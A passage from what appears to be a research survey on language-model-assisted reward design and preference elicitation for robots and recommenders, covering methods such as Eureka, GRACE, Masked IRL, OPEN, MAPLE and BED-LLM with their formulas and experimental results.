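The researchers added a few simple choices to RDA. The resulting method does not use the task score during its search, but it still outranked every published method except REvolve. The researchers chose the combination by its task score on four development tasks, so the score influenced the method indirectly, but the ranking held when they excluded those tasks.

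### How generated rewards fail

A search over reward programs discards the bad ones, which hides how often the model writes them. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model gets very few attempts. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in 13 environments. Nine were grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent ordinarily receives no reward until it finishes the task, so the model had to add rewards along the way.

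They compared having the model write its program in a single attempt with letting it revise the program up to three times after short training runs. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes at the end of training in four of the grid worlds, averaged over ten runs.

| Grid world | No added reward | One attempt | With revisions | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
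| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

In LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did better without the rewards the model added. Wang and colleagues found two common kinds of failure. In reward flooding, small rewards for routine actions add up to more than the reward for completing the task. One program gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles collecting it, succeeding only about 5 per cent of the time. The other kind came from errors about the environment's code, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to make a difference.

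During revision, an automatic check looked for signs of these failures, such as a high average reward with few successes, and the model received any warnings along with its code and the training results. These warnings seem to have mattered less than a general list of common mistakes. Given only the training results, the model reached 68.6 per cent on DoorKey and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor. With the list added but no warnings, it reached 87.6 and 70.7 per cent.

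Wang and colleagues then ran a stricter test in which the first attempt already had that list and a full description of the interface. They tried three models on two tasks, and the gain from revising was not statistically significant in any of the six cases after correction for multiple comparisons. A strong model given this information leaves much less for revision to fix. Claude Opus 5, for example, succeeded 91.1 per cent of the time on one task and 84.2 per cent on the other with its first attempts, and 99.9 per cent on both after revision.

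First attempts also vary widely. For DoorKey, the researchers ran training five times with each of five programs that the model had written for the same task. The choice of program explained an estimated 96 per cent of the variation in success, with an interval from 66 to 100 per cent. A designer who asks for only one program cannot see how much the results vary between programs.

Automatic checks can make a reward function worse when they define success wrongly. Simulated running robots have no finish line, so the check counted zero successes and flagged reward hacking every time. The language model then removed useful parts of its reward function. With the revised rewards, a one-legged hopping robot averaged a return of 525, compared with 882 after ordinary training for the same number of episodes.

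A reward program can also produce a robot that scores well on its task but behaves unacceptably. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors rated videos of trained robots. In one collection of humanoid tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. In another collection, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well, although it once pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

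Two raters is a small sample, but hardly anyone would dispute the verdict on the itch-scratching. People who ask for a scratch don't mention a limit on force because they take it for granted. A prior learned from human text should supply this kind of unstated preference, but if the score guiding the search ignores force, nothing in the search preserves that preference.

### One winner and no posterior

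When GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, it is sampling from an implicit prior:

R₁, …, R₁₆ ~ P(R | task description, code)

Eureka then trains a policy π on each program and keeps the program whose policy has the highest task score, F(π). A Bayesian value learner would keep all 16 programs and reweight them by how well each explained something the person had done. The task score can't provide these weights because it measures how well a policy meets a standard fixed in advance, which is not a likelihood. Eureka's main search uses no observations of the person.

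The search also ignores how often the model proposes each kind of program. Suppose that 15 of 16 programs for the itch penalise excessive force and one does not. If that one trains the highest-scoring policy, the search selects it, regardless of how many of the others penalise excessive force.

At the messy desk, a designer might score robots by how much of the surface they clear. Throwing the papers away and filing them would score equally well, and leaving them alone would score worse. The search would therefore drop every reward function that leads the robot to leave the papers alone, even if most of the batch did so. The robot would be left with one reward function and no record that the owner might want something else, so it would have no reason to ask. This matters when the instruction leaves room for different wishes, but not for a task like opening scissors, where the score captures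 all that anyone wants.

More rounds of search don't bring the best reward program closer to the reward written by the benchmark's designers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures the distance between each round's best program and the designers' reward, on a scale where 0 means both favour the same behaviour and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On ten robot-arm tasks, the programs from Eureka and RDA were about 0.2 from the designers' reward. Over five rounds, the average distance rose slightly for all four methods tested. It fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. Programs closer to the designers' reward didn't train better policies.

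The first round's winning reward functions were far closer to the benchmark's reward than chance would predict, which suggests that the model's prior contains information about these tasks. Some of that may be recall, because the benchmarks are public and may have been in the model's training data. The benchmark's reward is also only one hand-made training signal, so closeness to it doesn't measure closeness to what anyone actually wants.

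### When nobody has written a score

Without a task score, Eureka stops at its fourth step, because it has 16 trained policies and no way to tell which is best. Comparing their total rewards doesn't help, since each reward program uses its own scale. The training statistics still show whether the robot learned to increase each reward term, but not whether that term was useful for the task.

Ma and colleagues recognised that a task score might be unavailable or might not match what people want. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic statistics with written comments on how a humanoid was running, and GPT-4 used these to write one reward program per round. Twenty students then compared the resulting runner with the one that had the highest task score. A large majority preferred the runner shaped by the comments, although it was a little slower.

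The interactive version of Text2Reward (2024) also relies on written comments. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the language model writes a reward program from an instruction and a compact description of the environment, a person watches videos of the trained robot, and the model revises the program in response to their comments. Nobody ranks the programs, so if the model misunderstands a comment, its revision can replace a better program.

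REvolve is designed for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to put into numbers. People choose the better of two videos, and their choices determine each reward program's Elo rating, as wins and losses do for chess players. Programs with higher ratings are more likely to become the starting points for new ones, and people's written criticisms are added to the prompt. The benchmark study tested a version that used the task score in place of people, so REvolve's first place there is little evidence of how well human comparisons work.

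A system built for the racing game Gran Turismo needs less human time. One model describes pairs of clips, a language model picks the better driver, and a person comments only on the overall winner. This replaces most of the person's judgements with a model's predictions of them, which are least reliable when the video doesn't show what matters. In the benchmark study, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on the robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on the assistive tasks, where contact force is hard to see. The two raters also agreed less about whether a movement looked natural (0.54) than about whether the robot had finished the task (0.83), so pooling several people's rankings of how a task is done may hide real differences between them.

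Human comparisons do contain the evidence about the person that a task score lacks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of analysing such choices, the probability that someone who wants R prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B | R) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R(A) is the total reward that R gives to the behaviour in clip A. This is a likelihood, and Bayes' rule could use it to reweight a whole batch of programs after each choice, just as other systems use demonstrations to fit reward code. REvolve and the Gran Turismo system instead credit each program with the success of the robot trained on it. A program might describe a gentle scratch perfectly and still lose because its robot never learned to reach the arm, even if it would have predicted the patient's choice between any two of the other videos.

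## Learning a reward from demonstrations with a language model's help

People can also show what they want. Someone takes hold of a robot arm and guides it through a task, and an algorithm looks for reward functions that would explain the path. The usual likelihood, from a method called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, applies Ramachandran and Amir's idea to whole paths instead of single actions:

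P(τ | R) ∝ exp(R(τ))

where R(τ) is the total reward that R gives to the path τ. A handful of demonstrations usually fits many reward functions equally well, and several recent systems use a language model to narrow them down.

### One path, many rewards

Suppose a person guides an arm carrying a cup across a table three times. A laptop always stands 10 cm from the table's left edge, and the cup always passes well to the right of it. Let x be the cup's distance from the left edge in centimetres, so that its distance from the laptop is x − 10. If staying away from the laptop has weight a and staying away from the edge has weight b, the reward at each step is

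a(x − 10) + bx = (a + b)x − 10a

The last term is the same for every path of a given length, so the demonstrations can reveal a + b but not a or b separately. Someone who cares only about the laptop (a = 1, b = 0) and someone who cares only about the edge (a = 0, b = 1) would guide the cup identically. Someone who cares about neither and just wants the cup near their own seat on the right might also guide it this way. If the laptop is then moved to the right-hand side, a robot that learned to avoid the laptop steers left, while one that learned to avoid the edge steers towards the laptop.

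Unlike the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, this one would shrink with more varied demonstrations, but guiding an arm by hand is slow. Variation can also be hard to interpret. If the cup passes the laptop at many different distances, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express this by giving each feature (a measurable quantity such as distance from the laptop) its own reliability βᵢ as well as a weight θᵢ:

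P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) is the feature's total along the path. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ gives the same likelihood, and the demonstrations contain no information about how much the person cares.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, simulated a task close to the laptop example. One robot learned its reward from all 97 numbers describing the scene. When the researchers moved the laptop, the robot's paths scored 0.38 on a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, no better than paths chosen at random.

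ALGAE starts with a short list of features. GPT-4o compares the demonstration with the best path under the current reward, names a missing feature that would explain the difference, and writes code to measure it. Inverse reinforcement learning then sets the weights, and the cycle repeats until the reward explains the demonstration. With the laptop moved, ALGAE scored 0.93. The score was 0.54 when GPT-4o listed the features in advance from only a description of the task, partly because many of the features it listed didn't matter. However, ALGAE's test for when to stop used the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have. *ELEMENTAL*, which also combines language with demonstrations, leaves the weights to inverse reinforcement learning too, because language models struggle to balance the importance of different features.

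### Feature relevance as a prior

A list of relevant features is a prior over reward functions, because it makes any reward function that depends on anything else improbable or impossible. Merker and colleagues explicitly use a language model to supply this prior. They ask GPT-5.2 which of eight features a typical person would consider necessary for doing the task safely and successfully. The model's yes-or-no answers select one of the 256 possible subsets.

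An instruction often leaves out things that matter to the user. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who says "throw away the can" but also wants the robot to keep away from electronics. A system that keeps only what is relevant to the instruction would drop a laptop from the robot's representation of the scene. In the paper's method, when the user behaves differently in two scenes and the instruction doesn't account for the difference, GPT-4 proposes hidden preferences that would explain it and gives each a probability. The robot adopts the most probable preference, or asks the user if none stands out.

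### Masked IRL

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use relevance to define a penalty. Their robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers give the gripper's position and rotation, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number 1 if the robot needs that number to follow the instruction and 0 if not. These marks form the mask, m.

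A neural network then learns one reward function for all instructions, r(s | ℓ), which scores a state s given an instruction ℓ. During training, the system adds random noise to one number at a time and checks whether the score changes. If s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise in its j-th number, the masking loss is

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

The factor 1 − mⱼ removes the penalty for the numbers that GPT-4o marked as relevant. Training minimises L_IRL + λ L_mask, where L_IRL is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations, and λ is 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot. In Bayesian terms, this finds the most probable reward function under a prior proportional to exp(−λ L_mask), which gives a low but nonzero probability to rewards that depend on numbers GPT-4o marked as irrelevant.

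Even a perfect mask leaves some ambiguity. For "Stay away from the laptop", the mask has to keep the positions of the gripper and the laptop. If the laptop is always near the table's left edge in the demonstrations, a reward for avoiding that edge can fit them too. That reward needs only the gripper's position, so it incurs no penalty, and only demonstrations with the laptop elsewhere can rule it out. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a similar limit in a simulated feeding task, where removing irrelevant features didn't help because the misleading correlation involved the spoon's position relative to its target, which was relevant.

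People also leave things out of instructions, saying only "Stay away" or "Table". GPT-5 then compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and rewrites the instruction, perhaps as "Stay away from the table". If the demonstration seems to avoid two objects, GPT-5 can return two instructions. GPT-4o then makes masks from the rewritten instructions. Because the demonstration influences both the prior and the likelihood, an unrepresentative one does more damage than it would under Bayes' rule.

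For the simulated tests, Hwang and colleagues gave each of five features a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which makes 242 possible preferences. The features were the distances to the table, laptop, person and person's face, and the angle of the mug. The network trained on 40 preferences and then briefly on 30 new ones, with up to ten demonstrations of each. The researchers compared it with two baselines:

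- LC-RL, which reads the instruction but has no mask.
- Explicit masking, which sets every number marked 0 to zero before the network sees it.

The evaluation measured how often the learned reward gave the better of two paths a higher score. Masked IRL did at least as well as LC-RL at every level of complexity, and up to 15 per cent better. LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. Explicit masking worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o.

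Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. On preferences absent from training, Masked IRL had 44.8 per cent lower regret than LC-RL when it used GPT-4o's masks, and 59.4 per cent lower when it used perfect masks. The experts acted out assigned preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-4o identifies what matters to people acting on their own preferences.

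The test of ambiguous instructions used six simple preferences, such as staying close to the laptop. GPT-5's rewritten instructions included the right one 76.4 per cent of the time. Masked IRL trained on these rewrites had a 21.4 per cent higher win rate on new preferences than LC-RL trained on the ambiguous originals. The comparison somewhat favours Masked IRL, because the researchers trained it on the most accurate of five rounds of rewriting.

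### GRACE

A mask leaves the form of the reward function open. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the whole function as a program. Eureka needs a task score to choose between programs, whereas GRACE chooses by how well they separate an expert's behaviour from other behaviour:

1. The language model studies some of the expert's demonstrations and writes an initial set of programs, each of which turns a state into a number.
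2. The system scores every program's fitness on states from the demonstrations and states from an agent acting at random.
3. It picks programs to revise, favouring the fitter ones, and shows the language model their code along with states they scored badly.
4. The language model writes new versions, and the system keeps the fittest of the old and new programs. It then returns to step 3, for up to 100 generations.
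5. An agent trains briefly on the best program. Its behaviour joins the non-expert examples, and the search can resume.

The fitness of a program r is

f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states

with D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s)), where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. D(s) estimates the probability that a state came from the expert, so f works like a log-likelihood. GRACE picks programs to revise with probability proportional to exp(f), which is what Bayes' rule would give if the current programs had equal priors. But f uses averages, so a thousand demonstrations would not sharpen these probabilities more than ten similar ones. In the end, GRACE keeps only the fittest program.

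Sapora and colleagues first tested GRACE on four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The baselines, GAIL and AIRL, train neural networks to recognise expert behaviour and use those networks as rewards. Each baseline had 200 demonstrations in this test. The table gives the average return, measured with the true reward.

| Robot | Trained on true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL | AIRL |
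|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 6521 | 6512 |

GRACE came close to or beat the baselines except on the humanoid, possibly because language models process poorly the long lists of numbers that describe its body. The search took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

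The program for the hopping robot rewards positive values of the sixth number in the state, because the expert's states tended to have them, and contains nothing about hopping. It also lowers the reward as either of the first two numbers moves away from zero in either direction, although its comments describe this as a bonus for negative values. The language model had no description of the task or of what the numbers meant, so its knowledge of what people want could hardly have contributed.

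There is more scope to use that knowledge in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert demonstrations per level, GRACE's programs perfectly separated expert states from other states on data held out from the search. An agent trained on a single GRACE reward covering many levels succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the true reward and 31 per cent for GAIL, which had 2,000 demonstrations per level.

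Three levels were new, so their rewards could not have been in the public code used to train the language model. On one, the agent had to open the door that matched a key's colour, and it succeeded 35 per cent of the time with GRACE's reward and 79 per cent with the true one. GRACE's strong results on the familiar levels may therefore be partly due to the language model reproducing reward code from its training data. The other two new levels provide little evidence, because even with the true reward the agent succeeded only 0 and 9 per cent of the time.

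The last test used AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, with three tasks in the clock app and 8 to 12 human demonstrations of each. The programs again reached perfect accuracy, but Sapora and colleagues report the trained agent's success only as a curve. The program for setting a timer gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the right tab, up to 0.7 more as correct digits appear, and 100 once the time matches the request, whether or not the timer is running. Someone who wanted the timer started could find and correct the condition for the final reward, which would be much harder with a neural network.

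### When the model leaves out something that matters

Suppose GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant. Masked IRL then penalises any reward that uses it and favours other explanations of the demonstrations, such as distance from the table's edge. If the laptop moves between demonstrations, those explanations fit badly. As the formula is written, L_IRL grows with each demonstration, while L_mask does not because it is an average, so enough varied demonstrations can outweigh the mistake. Explicit masking withholds the laptop's position from the network, so no number of demonstrations can correct the mistake. Rewards that depend on the laptop's position therefore have zero prior, as they did with the designer's list in the desk example, except that a language model now makes the omission.

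Hwang and colleagues did not deliberately remove a relevant number to test this, but they measured the precision and recall of GPT-4o's masks in the ambiguity experiment. Precision is the share of the numbers GPT-4o marked as relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that it marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
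| Rewritten by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o kept every number that mattered and erred only by keeping some unnecessary ones. Rewriting vague instructions made the masks more precise but did not recover the missing numbers. Recall may even have fallen slightly, though the drop was little more than the measurement error. Dropped numbers may explain the poor results of explicit masking in the larger simulation, as the researchers suggest, but they don't report recall there.

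A wrong exclusion would be harder to correct in Merker and colleagues' system, which never asks about a feature that GPT-5.2 judged irrelevant. Their simulated people did not care about any of the four distractors (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker), so excluding them could do no harm. If someone had wanted the cup kept away from the apple, they would have had no chance to say so.

GRACE sometimes omitted task requirements from its reward programs. On a level that requires opening two doors in a set order, it often generated programs that ignored the order. On another, which requires sorting balls into rooms, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping the balls anywhere. Fitness can't reveal such an omission unless some example violates the missing requirement, and an agent moving at random will seldom open both doors in the wrong order. Sapora and colleagues write that a relevant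 counterexample easily fixes the problem, but they give no figures for how often the problem occurs or how well the fix works. Step 5 could generate counterexamples automatically, since an agent trained on the faulty program may make the mistake, but the BabyAI and AndroidWorld experiments did not include that step.

GRACE can add a forgotten feature in any revision, whereas Masked IRL's mask stays fixed during training and its influence can only decrease. Neither adjustment helps if the laptop stood beside the left edge in every example. A program that avoids the edge would have the same fitness as one that avoids the laptop, and the robot's behaviour would depend on which program the language model happened to write.

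## Choosing what to ask a person

If a robot has only seen demonstrations in which the laptop is beside the table's left edge, it can't tell whether the person is avoiding the laptop or the edge, but it can ask. It has to choose its questions well, because people will answer only a few. Many systems choose the question with the highest expected information gain, a measure that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 for choosing experiments.

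### Expected information gain

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, in bits:

H(R) = −Σ P(R) log₂ P(R)

It is 0 when one hypothesis is certain and 2 bits when four hypotheses are equally probable. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy of the current beliefs minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(R) − Σ P(y | q) H(R | y, q)

The sum covers the possible answers y, each weighted by its probability under the current beliefs.

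Suppose a person has one of four equally likely preferences, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and answers yes-or-no questions truthfully. If two of the preferences would lead to a yes, either answer leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the answer provides 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information. If only one preference would lead to a yes, a yes identifies the preference, but this happens only a quarter of the time. A no leaves three possibilities, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the answer provides about 0.81 bits on average.

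The gain also equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the person's preference. This version helps identify questions whose answers are unpredictable but useless. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with invented numbers for a game of guessing a celebrity. Whether the celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal is very uncertain (0.89 bits), but it would be almost as uncertain if the player knew who the celebrity was (0.88 bits), so asking gains only 0.01 bits. Asking whether the celebrity is European gains 0.80 bits.

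Because the gain depends on the prior, a bad prior leads to bad questions as well as bad guesses. For the messy desk, assuming truthful answers, the gains in bits are:

| Prior on throwing the papers away, filing them, leaving them | "May I move the papers?" | "Should I throw the papers away?" |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's list: 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Language model: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
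| Overconfident language model: 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Uniform: one third each | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The designer's robot has no reason to ask whether it may move the papers, since its prior rules out the owner saying no. If it asks about throwing them away and the owner says no, it becomes certain that the owner wants them filed. The overconfident model includes the third possibility, but a robot using it that interrupts people only when it expects to gain at least half a bit of information would ask nothing and start throwing papers away. Choosing questions by expected information gain also ignores how bad each mistake would be, so losing a needed paper counts as no worse than filing an unwanted one.

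### Letting the model converse

The simplest approach lets the language model choose the questions without a separate calculation. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) calls this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. GPT-4 questioned a person for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. In one version it made up examples for the person to judge, in another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in a third it asked open-ended ones.

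The study had 388 participants and three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of talking to GPT-4. In the article task, others labelled articles the researchers had selected at random or for variety. The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer after learning about them, minus the probability it gave before.

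Conversation improved the predictions in all three tasks, though for email addresses the gain was statistically significant only with the made-up examples. GATE beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons of final scores, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. In the email task, GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

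These scores measure how much the conversation improved on GPT-4's unaided guess, not how good that guess was. No single guess could have suited everyone, because the participants disagreed widely. Their yes-or-no answers to each test question had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

### Calculating which question to ask

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) write in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* that GPT-4 tends to ask relevant questions that reveal little. Their system had to find out which of ten similar products, such as phone cases, a simulated customer wanted. GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions at a time, and the system used expected information gain to choose among them.

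The reward hypotheses were the ten listed products, each with a prior probability of one tenth. GPT-4 generated the candidate questions and judged whether an answer was consistent with each product's description. The likelihood was 1 if it was consistent and 0 if it was not.

The researchers ran 150 of these tasks and compared the method with GPT-4 acting as an ordinary seller and with ReAct, which prompts the model to reason before asking. After three questions, the method found the right product more often than either baseline did after four. This is close to the limit, because there are 3.32 bits of uncertainty among ten equally likely products and a yes-or-no question can remove at most one bit.

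Likelihoods of 0 are risky because one wrong judgement about a description permanently eliminates a product. The experiment probably understates this risk because GPT-4 also played the customer, and its answers were more likely than a real customer's to agree with its own reading of the descriptions. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4 to simulate people, and found that it imitated them well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions.

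### Features from the model, weights from the answers

A list of ten products can't represent someone's taste in news. For that task, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divided the work between GPT-4 and a Bayesian linear model. Their system, OPEN, works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 names ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
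2. The ranking sets the prior over the person's weight for each feature.
3. The Bayesian model considers every comparison between two imaginary articles with two features each, and picks the one with the greatest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 puts the comparison into words and writes an example of each article.
5. The person chooses, and the Bayesian model updates the weights using the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The process then returns to step 3.

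The prior for the weight of the feature ranked i is

θᵢ = wᵢ zᵢ, with zᵢ ~ N(0, σ²) and wᵢ = 1.2 − 0.12i

so the weights of important features can vary more. But every weight has an average of zero. GPT-4's ranking therefore tells the system that science matters to readers, but not whether a given reader likes or dislikes it.

Between 39 and 48 people tested each combination of questioning method and prediction method. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN had the largest gain in accuracy over time. It gained more from its own comparisons than from comparisons that GPT-4 chose unaided. It also did better than a version that showed people the comparisons as raw lists of features. Given the same answers to OPEN's questions, the Bayesian model improved more in accuracy than GPT-4.

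The last result is hard to interpret. OPEN starts with a prior centred on zero, which gives each article in a pair a roughly even chance of being preferred. GPT-4 may start with better predictions, which would leave it less room to improve. The comparison between ways of choosing questions doesn't have this problem, because OPEN made the predictions in both cases.

One participant who answered GPT-4's open-ended questions complained that it ignored much of what they said, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Handa and colleagues concluded that these questions relied too heavily on GPT-4's prior assumptions about people. Participants weren't good at stating their own priorities either. Their own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned from their answers.

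### Starting from an instruction

A single sentence from a person often indicates the direction of their preferences, which OPEN's prior doesn't include. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) uses a language model to turn an instruction, such as a request for a safe, scenic drive, into several sets of numerical weights, and assigns a high initial probability to sets close to these. The person then compares pairs of routes and can explain their choices in words. The language model uses these explanations to revise its weights.

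They tested MAPLE with simulated people on two tasks. One was planning car routes using ten concepts, such as safety and scenery, and the other was a simplified household robot. The baseline, B-REX, learned from the same kind of comparisons without any language. These are the results for the household robot after five comparisons:

| Method | Accuracy in predicting preferences | Extra cost of the robot's behaviour |
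|---|---|---|
| B-REX, no language | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| MAPLE with Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| MAPLE with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| MAPLE with Mistral Large 2 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 3.90 |

Language usually helped, but with GPT-4o mini the robot behaved much worse than it did without language, because the model inferred badly wrong weights from some instructions. This problem did not show up in its prediction accuracy. On the routing task, B-REX approached MAPLE's accuracy as the number of comparisons grew, so most of MAPLE's benefit came early.

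MAPLE chooses comparisons by a score called the variance ratio instead of expected information gain. To compute it, MAPLE finds the probability of the less likely answer under each candidate set of weights and averages these probabilities. As the formula is written, a comparison scores highest when the two routes are almost equally good under every candidate. People find such comparisons hard, and their answers reveal little. Expected information gain would subtract the uncertainty that comes from these near-ties.

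The results fit this explanation. The simulated people could answer about 64 per cent of all the routing questions but only 43 per cent of those the score selected. Having a language model check whether the person could probably answer raised the second figure to 58 per cent.

### More hypotheses, equal weights

Newer systems let the model generate the reward hypotheses as well as the questions. In Choudhury and colleagues' BED-LLM, a language model lists varied hypotheses, and the system discards those that conflict with earlier answers. It gives the remaining hypotheses equal probabilities and asks the question with the greatest expected information gain. The likelihoods are the model's probabilities for each possible answer, so they can reflect uncertainty, unlike those of Piriyakulkij and colleagues.

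The equal probabilities replace the model's own prior, which Choudhury and colleagues found to be heavily overconfident. In one guessing game, they asked a model 200 times for a random famous person who fitted the first two answers. It mostly named the same few very famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh.

In tests, the system played 20 Questions, with another copy of the model or a different model answering. The table shows the percentage of 100 targets that GPT-4o identified in each category.

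| Category | GPT-4o asks directly | Most even split | BED-LLM | BED-LLM with GPT-4o's raw beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45 | 83 | 93 | 25 |
| Celebrities | 45 | 63 | 86 | 52 |
| Things | 34 | 40 | 64 | 19 |

The second method assumes that each hypothesis determines the answer and looks for the question that divides the hypotheses most evenly. The last column comes closest to testing a model's own prior against a uniform one, and the model's prior does far worse. But the raw-beliefs version also omits the check against earlier answers, which matters a lot. In one game, GPT-4o mini still proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after an answer had established that the target was male. The target lists also deliberately included obscure names, which disadvantages a prior that favours famous ones.

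A second test used 200 descriptions of film tastes that a language model wrote from real people's ratings. BED-LLM asked five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. Its recommendations scored higher than those from direct questioning, but a language model both answered the questions and scored the films.

Other recent work changes what the questions are meant to find out. A system can waste questions on weights that don't affect its recommendation, so *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty about the ranking of the available options, in this case investment portfolios. *VISTA* (2026) picks survey questions by how much they are expected to reveal about the specific answers it must later predict. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the best first question was expected to reveal.

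A system can score every possible question exactly if the list is short enough, as *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) does with 15 criteria. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to ask general questions before specific ones, without calculating information gain.

Tiwari and colleagues also object that OPEN's features may not predict real decisions, because a language model made them up. GUIDE instead takes its initial preference dimensions and its prior from a survey of American investors. With simulated investors, GUIDE made better early recommendations than OPEN, but its wider range of question types made its later recommendations less stable.

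### The model's prior against a uniform one

The language model's contribution to these systems ranges from wording to almost everything.

| System | What the language model supplies | Prior before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, by Li and colleagues | Questions and predictions | Implicit in GPT-4 |
| Product search, by Piriyakulkij and colleagues | Candidate questions and likelihoods | Uniform over ten listed products |
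| OPEN, by Handa and colleagues | Features, their ranking and the wording | Centred on zero, wider for higher-ranked features |
| MAPLE, by Mahmud and colleagues | Initial weights and revisions after explanations | Concentrated near the model's weights |
| BED-LLM, by Choudhury and colleagues | Hypotheses, candidate questions and likelihoods | Uniform over the model's hypotheses |
| GUIDE, by Tiwari and colleagues | Wording, readings of free text and new dimensions | Based on survey data |

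None of the papers on the first four systems tests a model's unaided prior against a uniform one. MAPLE's comparison with B-REX comes closest, but MAPLE's initial weights already reflect the person's instruction, so its advantage includes the effect of that instruction.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, provide a cleaner test. A simulated person demonstrates how to carry a cup or a kitchen utensil but neglects one or two of the features they care about. The robot then asks them to choose between pairs of paths, selected by expected information gain. The researchers compared three priors:

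- The first is uniform over all possible feature weights, which the robot then updates using the demonstrations.
- The second adds GPT-5.2's judgement of which features are irrelevant, and pulls their weights towards zero.
- The third also discards whatever the demonstrations suggested about the neglected features.

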